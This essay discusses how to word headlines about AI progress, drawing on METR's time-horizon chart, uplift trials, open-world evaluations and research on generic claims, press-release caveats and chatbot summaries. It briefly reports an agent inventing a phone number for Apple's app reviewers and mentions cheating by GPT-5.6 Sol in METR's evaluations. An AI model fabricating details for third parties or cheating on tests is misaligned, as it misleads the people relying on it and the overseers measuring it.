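The largest gaps between time saved and value come from what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had rarely thought such apps worth building before, so the time saved was huge compared with their value.

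METR's first trial comes closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, because the developers mostly listed work they would have done anyway. A claim that AI made someone's latest project ten times faster is about new tasks. In a May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, listed on METR's *Research* page, the median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. The value of work is the right quantity for a headline about productivity, but these figures are self-reported, and METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain.

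METR uses the same distinction to question Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory combined the share of work tasks for which people regularly use Claude (about 11%) with an estimated 80% time saving on those tasks. But people tend to give Claude the tasks it is good at. It might translate one paragraph five times as fast as a person without speeding up all of a translator's work that much.

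### Null results have a scope too

A study that finds no clear effect can lead to a headline as broad as "AI doesn't help". Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this in the title of their randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial found no significant difference in how many novices completed a set of laboratory procedures with and without a language model. The title specifies mid-2025 models and novice users, so readers can see that the result doesn't cover 2026 models or trained biologists.

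For the new developers in METR's second trial, the result was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval included both a 15% time saving and a 9% slowdown. It is accurate to say that the trial did not detect an effect, but not that AI has no effect, because that would rule out both of those possibilities. A claim that an effect is negligible is supported only if the whole interval is close to zero.

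A headline claim also needs to stay within the outcome and period studied. Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the use of new apps during the apps' first three months. That doesn't rule out that the apps will gain users later, or that AI has improved existing apps.

### Open-world evaluations

Trials with hundreds of tasks are hard to run when each task takes weeks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying a few long, realistic tasks in detail. These "open-world evaluations" typically take place in a real setting with live services, and researchers read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on one score. A person may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

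In the first case, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which included completing Apple's forms, providing a privacy policy and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The logs showed that it had invented a phone number to give Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have recorded. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

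One success shows that something is possible, and institutions can treat it as a warning before the capability becomes common. App stores, for example, might prepare for large numbers of automated submissions. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt.

A handful of cases is even weaker evidence for a trend. Suppose an older and a newer model each have a 50% chance of completing a task, and researchers run each once. There is a 25% chance that the older model will fail and the newer one succeed, which would look like progress even though the newer model is no better. This is why Kapoor and colleagues say these evaluations can't cleanly rank models.

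The task can also become easier over time. An agent with internet access might find an account of an earlier attempt, so a later success could come from looking up the answer. If people help the agent more in one run than in another, the difference in results can look like a change in its ability.

To measure a trend this way, researchers would need to run several models many times on comparable tasks, with the same budget and the same rules for human help. That could be very expensive. A single Anthropic experiment in building a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer, cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs and human interventions, and where possible how often an agent succeeds for a given budget. One run is enough to support a headline such as "AI agent publishes a simple iPhone app with one human intervention", but not "AI agents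 are getting better at publishing apps".

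## How to word the headline, and how readers take qualified claims

Most people who hear about a trend in AI never read the study behind it. They see a headline, a chart or a chatbot's summary, so they learn the claim's scope only if that short version states it. Research on how readers interpret such short versions comes mainly from psychology and medicine, and its results are the best available guide for headlines about AI.

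### How often scientists drop the scope

Linguists call a sentence like "AI capability is doubling" a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't say how much of the category it covers. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is another. Generics are easy to read and sometimes justified, but readers can't tell from them whether a finding applies to a few cases or nearly all.

DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, looked for generic language in nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), they found it in 89% of the research summaries. Callanan gives the example of writing "What 5-year-olds do" when the evidence is only about the 5-year-olds in one study. In *how scientists communicate*, a short account of the research, DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman add that such small differences in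 wording changed how important readers thought the findings were.

*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) reviewed 533 studies that four leading medical journals published between January 2022 and May 2023. It called a claim "generalized" if it went beyond the people studied, for example by recommending a treatment for everyone with a condition. More than half of the articles (285) made at least one generalized claim, and only five of these named the sample's country or region in the claim.

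The review's most useful result for headline writers is that acknowledging a limitation had almost no connection with making narrower claims. Researchers acknowledged limits on how far their results generalize in 335 articles, but still made a generalized claim in 175 of them (52%). The review's totals imply that they also made one in 110 of the 198 articles with no such acknowledgment (56%).

A generalized claim can still be true. For example, a drug tested only in the United States may work just as well in France. The review shows that authors often left out the scope, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong.

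Generalized claims appeared in 84% of articles in the *Lancet* and 19% in *JAMA*. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralization, while the *Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results. Peters and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain part of the difference, although their data can't rule out other causes.

### How readers respond to the wording

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how 432 people and two chatbots interpreted 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion had generic ("statins reduce the risk"), past-tense and hedged versions, the last using "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The table shows the average change from the generic version on a five-point scale.

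| Rating | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| How widely it applies | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of engaging with it | −0.05 | −0.07 |

People read the claim more narrowly when it was in the past tense, and found it just as credible and only very slightly less interesting. Hedging also made them read the claim more narrowly, but they found it less credible. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the generic form. Many disliked "might", and one objected that a writer "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

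For a trend, this favours "doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025" over "doubles every seven months" or "may be doubling". But the past tense isn't enough by itself for a general audience, because it lowered laypeople's ratings of how widely a claim applies by about half a point less than it lowered psychologists'. The study didn't test phrases that name the scope, such as "on software tasks", so it is only indirect evidence about those.

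The wording of a title may have little effect if people also read the abstract. In a randomized trial with 144 participants (*Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?*), a title that stated the conclusion had no significant effect on readers' confidence in the findings. The trial might have been too small to detect a modest effect, and its participants were attending a lecture on evidence-based medicine or critical evaluation. The result also may not apply to people who see only a headline on social media, because they don't read the abstract.

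### Whether caveats survive in the news

Caveats in press releases often reach the news and don't appear to reduce coverage, contrary to what writers often assume. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories about the same research. When a press release included a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Journalists covered 63% of the press releases with such a caveat and 47% of those without.

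These figures don't show that caveats attract coverage, because the press releases with caveats may have differed in other ways. But they also don't support the fear that caveats put journalists off. An earlier study by the same group, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, found no evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

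Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. For some releases, they suggested changing the headline and main claim to match the evidence. If the study was only observational, for example, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk". For others, they suggested stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions and some got neither.

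News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better claims, and in 52% when they hadn't. This was the only significant effect of the random assignment on news content. The difference was probably small because press officers were already writing careful headlines and could reject the suggestions. As a result, 76% of the final press-release headlines matched the evidence in one group and 70% in the other. In both groups, 55% of press releases got news coverage.

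The differences were larger when Adams and colleagues compared press releases by their final wording, although this comparison is no longer randomized.

| If the press release had | Share of news stories with the same feature | Share if the press release lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| A separate statement about cause and effect | 20% | Under 1% |

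In the trial by Adams and colleagues, careful wording in the main claim was much more likely to appear in the news than a separate caveat, partly because journalists often worded their main claims carefully anyway. This is some evidence for putting the scope in the main claim, where a journalist has to rewrite the claim to remove it. Adams and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply to other kinds of caution, but nobody has run the same trial with headlines about AI.

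### What chatbots do to qualified claims

Many people now get research findings from chatbot summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as generalized if it made a generic claim, stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action.

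Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. So did 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people on certain existing treatments. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

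Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made them generalize more. With that instruction, the number of generalized summaries rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were much more likely to generalize than the experts who summarized the same articles for doctors.

The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as generalizing, even if the summary still names the right patients, so some of these changes would mislead hardly anyone. The models are also from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. In the 2026 experiment on wording, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version as the best way to report a finding 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. This suggests that the preference for generics has persisted in newer models,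 although choosing a wording isn't the same as summarizing a paper.

### How people read METR's chart

Some readers applied METR's time-horizon chart beyond software tasks despite its published caveats. When METR released the chart in 2025, Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the paper didn't claim its findings applied to tasks in general, but that posts on social media did. None of the posts he saw considered that a trend in software tasks might not hold for other tasks. Some readers even took the chart as a forecast that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

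A year later, the first myth Thompson (2026) listed in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* was that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. He argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a popular meme. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, had also said that people were reading too much into the graph.

Kwa predicted in Grace Huckins's MIT Technology Review article, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (2026), that hype would keep stripping out the caveats whatever METR did. The studies of health news suggest that his prediction is too pessimistic about journalists, who often keep a caveat when the press release contains one. It is more plausible for social media, where people share the chart without the paper. The obvious response is to put the scope on the chart, for example by labelling the vertical axis "length of software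 tasks completed half the time".

A narrower claim might also have attracted less attention. Witkin argues that METR's benchmark wouldn't have had the same impact if METR had publicized its results on the messier half of the tasks instead. That is plausible, because those results were much less impressive. But adding the word "software" to the original chart would have reduced its impact much less than publicizing those results instead.

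### A procedure for wording the claim

A limitations section is useful to readers who want details, but it can't correct the headline for people who read nothing else. The following steps put the most important parts of the scope into the headline.

1. **Write the claim you want to make in one sentence.** This shows what you hope readers will conclude.
2. **List what the researchers measured.** The eight parts of a trend claim can serve as a checklist.
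3. **Mark each word in the claim that goes further than the list.** Common examples are "AI", "can", "humans" and any verb in the present tense.
4. **Look for evidence for each marked word.** For instance, results from other kinds of work could support changing "software tasks" to something broader.
5. **If there isn't enough evidence, narrow the word or state the condition.** "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks" is a condition. "May" is not, because it doesn't say what the claim depends on.
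6. **Put the qualifiers that would most change a reader's conclusion in the headline.** The others go directly below it, in the first sentence of the article or the chart's caption.
7. **Say what result would widen or narrow the claim.** This helps you update the headline when new evidence arrives.

The fourth step can also widen a claim that is too narrow. If a writer starts with "software tasks" and finds similar results for mathematics and science questions, the headline should mention those subjects too.

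### Choosing which qualifiers to keep

A headline with all eight parts would be unreadable. The parts differ greatly in how much they change the conclusion, so a writer can rank them and keep only the top few. The table ranks some of them using results for METR's tasks and the domains compared with those tasks.

| If the headline leaves out | A task length could change by | A doubling time could change from |
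|---|---|---|
| The kind of work | 40 to 100 times (software or computer use) | About 7 to 20 months (software or driving) |
| The human reference group | 5 to 18 times | No change if the ratio is constant |
| The success rate | 4 to 6 times in METR's 2025 paper, about 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6 | 207 to 204 days |
| The period | 2 times for every seven months between models | 196 to 89 days |
| The choice of curve | Up to about 1.5 times | 89 to about 99 days |

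A headline about what AI can do needs to state the kind of work, the human reference group and the success rate. A headline about how fast AI is improving needs to state the kind of work and the period, but the success rate can go in the next sentence because it hardly affects the doubling time.

For example, according to Thompson, METR found that Anthropic's latest model in February 2026 could complete "computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours". He names the kind of work but not the success rate. METR's later estimate for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours at 50% success and only about 70 minutes at 80%. The eight-word headline "AI completes 12-hour software tasks half the time" avoids the largest misunderstanding. The writer can explain in the next sentence that 12 hours is how long the tasks take a skilled person who is new to the code.

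The ranking can also change between models. How METR counted cheating would usually belong in the methods section, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it changed the time horizon by a factor of at least 24. A headline about that model's time horizon would have to mention the counting method or leave out the number.

Specific words often take no more space than vague ones. "Software tasks" is about as long as "AI capability", and "since 2024" is shorter than "at an astonishing pace".

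### Four claims rewritten

The four claims below are real, and they need different amounts of change. The first is Thompson's summary of what METR's chart seems to show, which he gives before correcting some common misunderstandings of the chart. The second is a translated headline from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). The third is a sentence about AI getting worse, from Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract. The last is from the title of METR's post on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code.

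| Original claim | Rewritten headline |
|---|---|
| The ability of AI models to handle "complex and useful tasks" is at least doubling every three to four months | Length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024 |
| "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" | GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Epoch AI's hardest maths benchmark |
| "newer models tended to perform worse in generalization accuracy than earlier ones" | Most newer chatbots tested in early 2025 overgeneralized medical findings more than their predecessors |
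| AI can already do "some" weeks-long coding tasks | AI can already rebuild some programs that would take an engineer weeks |

METR's chart is based on the length of self-contained software tasks, so "ability", "complex" and "useful" all go beyond what METR measured. "Three to four months" is a reasonable summary of METR's recent trend, but it needs a starting date. "At least" is harder to defend, because METR's later corrections mostly made recent progress look slower.

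The line below the headline could say that the models succeed at these tasks half the time, that the doubling time since 2019 has averaged closer to six and a half months, and that METR estimated the human times for most of the longest tasks. If people took less time on those tasks than METR estimated, the writer would have to report a longer doubling time. A similar rate of improvement on realistic office work would justify a broader headline.

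The "wall" in QbitAI's headline is Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult maths problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, but on a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores don't form a single trend because the problem sets differ, and one benchmark doesn't represent all of mathematics.

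A rough calculation shows how much the correction could matter. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the best score at launch should have been at most about 47% instead of 5%. Even in this extreme case, a headline can safely say that scores rose sharply. To measure the increase, researchers would have to run a 2025 model on the corrected problems. The line below the headline should give both scores and explain that the problems changed.

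Claims that AI is getting worse also need to be limited to the tasks that support them. The table covers 100 medical summaries that chatbots wrote when researchers asked only for a summary. It shows how many more of these summaries than of the original abstracts contained a generalized conclusion.

| Model family | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo: 30 | ChatGPT-4o: 45; ChatGPT-4.5: 21 |
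| LLaMA | LLaMA 2: 31 | LLaMA 3.3: 69 |
| Claude | Claude 2: −1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 11; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 20 |

Four of the five newer models did worse than the older model from the same family, but ChatGPT-4.5, the newest GPT model, did better. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. "Most newer chatbots" is therefore accurate, but a reader could mistake it for a claim about today's models, so the headline also needs the date. Repeating the test with 2026 models would show whether the trend continued.

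MirrorCode's original title is already careful, mainly because it says "some". A few clear successes are enough to support "AI can do some weeks-long coding tasks". Without "some", the title would be a generic claim, and earlier studies found that undergraduates took such claims to cover almost every member of a category. METR would then need evidence that AI succeeds on most coding tasks of that length.

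The rewritten version changes "coding tasks" to "rebuild programs" because an existing program to copy makes the job unusually well defined. An agent can run the original to see what its version should do, whereas software engineers often have to work out what their users want. Successes on weeks-long projects without an existing program to copy would justify the original, broader wording.

### Existing reporting rules

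NeurIPS, the conference that published METR's paper, requires authors to complete a checklist. They must first state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidance, claims should also reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize. This covers the sentences journalists are likely to quote, but authors assess their own papers, and a key sentence in METR's abstract still leaves out "software". A stricter rule could require authors to check each sentence that might be quoted on its own, including the title.

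In psychology, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper include a "Constraints on Generality" statement. Authors would say which people, materials, procedures and historical conditions they expect the finding to apply to, and why. For its trend, METR might state that it expects the doubling time to hold for other self-contained software tasks that a program can mark, but that there is no evidence yet on whether it holds for projects that depend on working with other people.

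The statement would help researchers who want to test the claim's limits, because they could see what the authors expect. But Simons and colleagues wanted it in the discussion section, and the review of medical articles found that acknowledging limits there does little to keep claims narrow. So authors should also check their title and abstract against the statement.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard record for AI test results. It replaces a bare score with a path through five levels. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes:

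1. Family: MATH
2. Collection: Artificial Analysis
3. Benchmark: MATH-500
4. Part of the benchmark: advanced maths
5. Scoring rule: accuracy

A writer who sees this path can tell that the score covers one part of one version of the benchmark, and that "GPT-5 has mastered maths" would claim much more than the score supports.

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, the results came from only one organization. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. For many AI headlines, a writer therefore can't complete the second step of the procedure, listing what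 was measured, without asking the people who ran the test.
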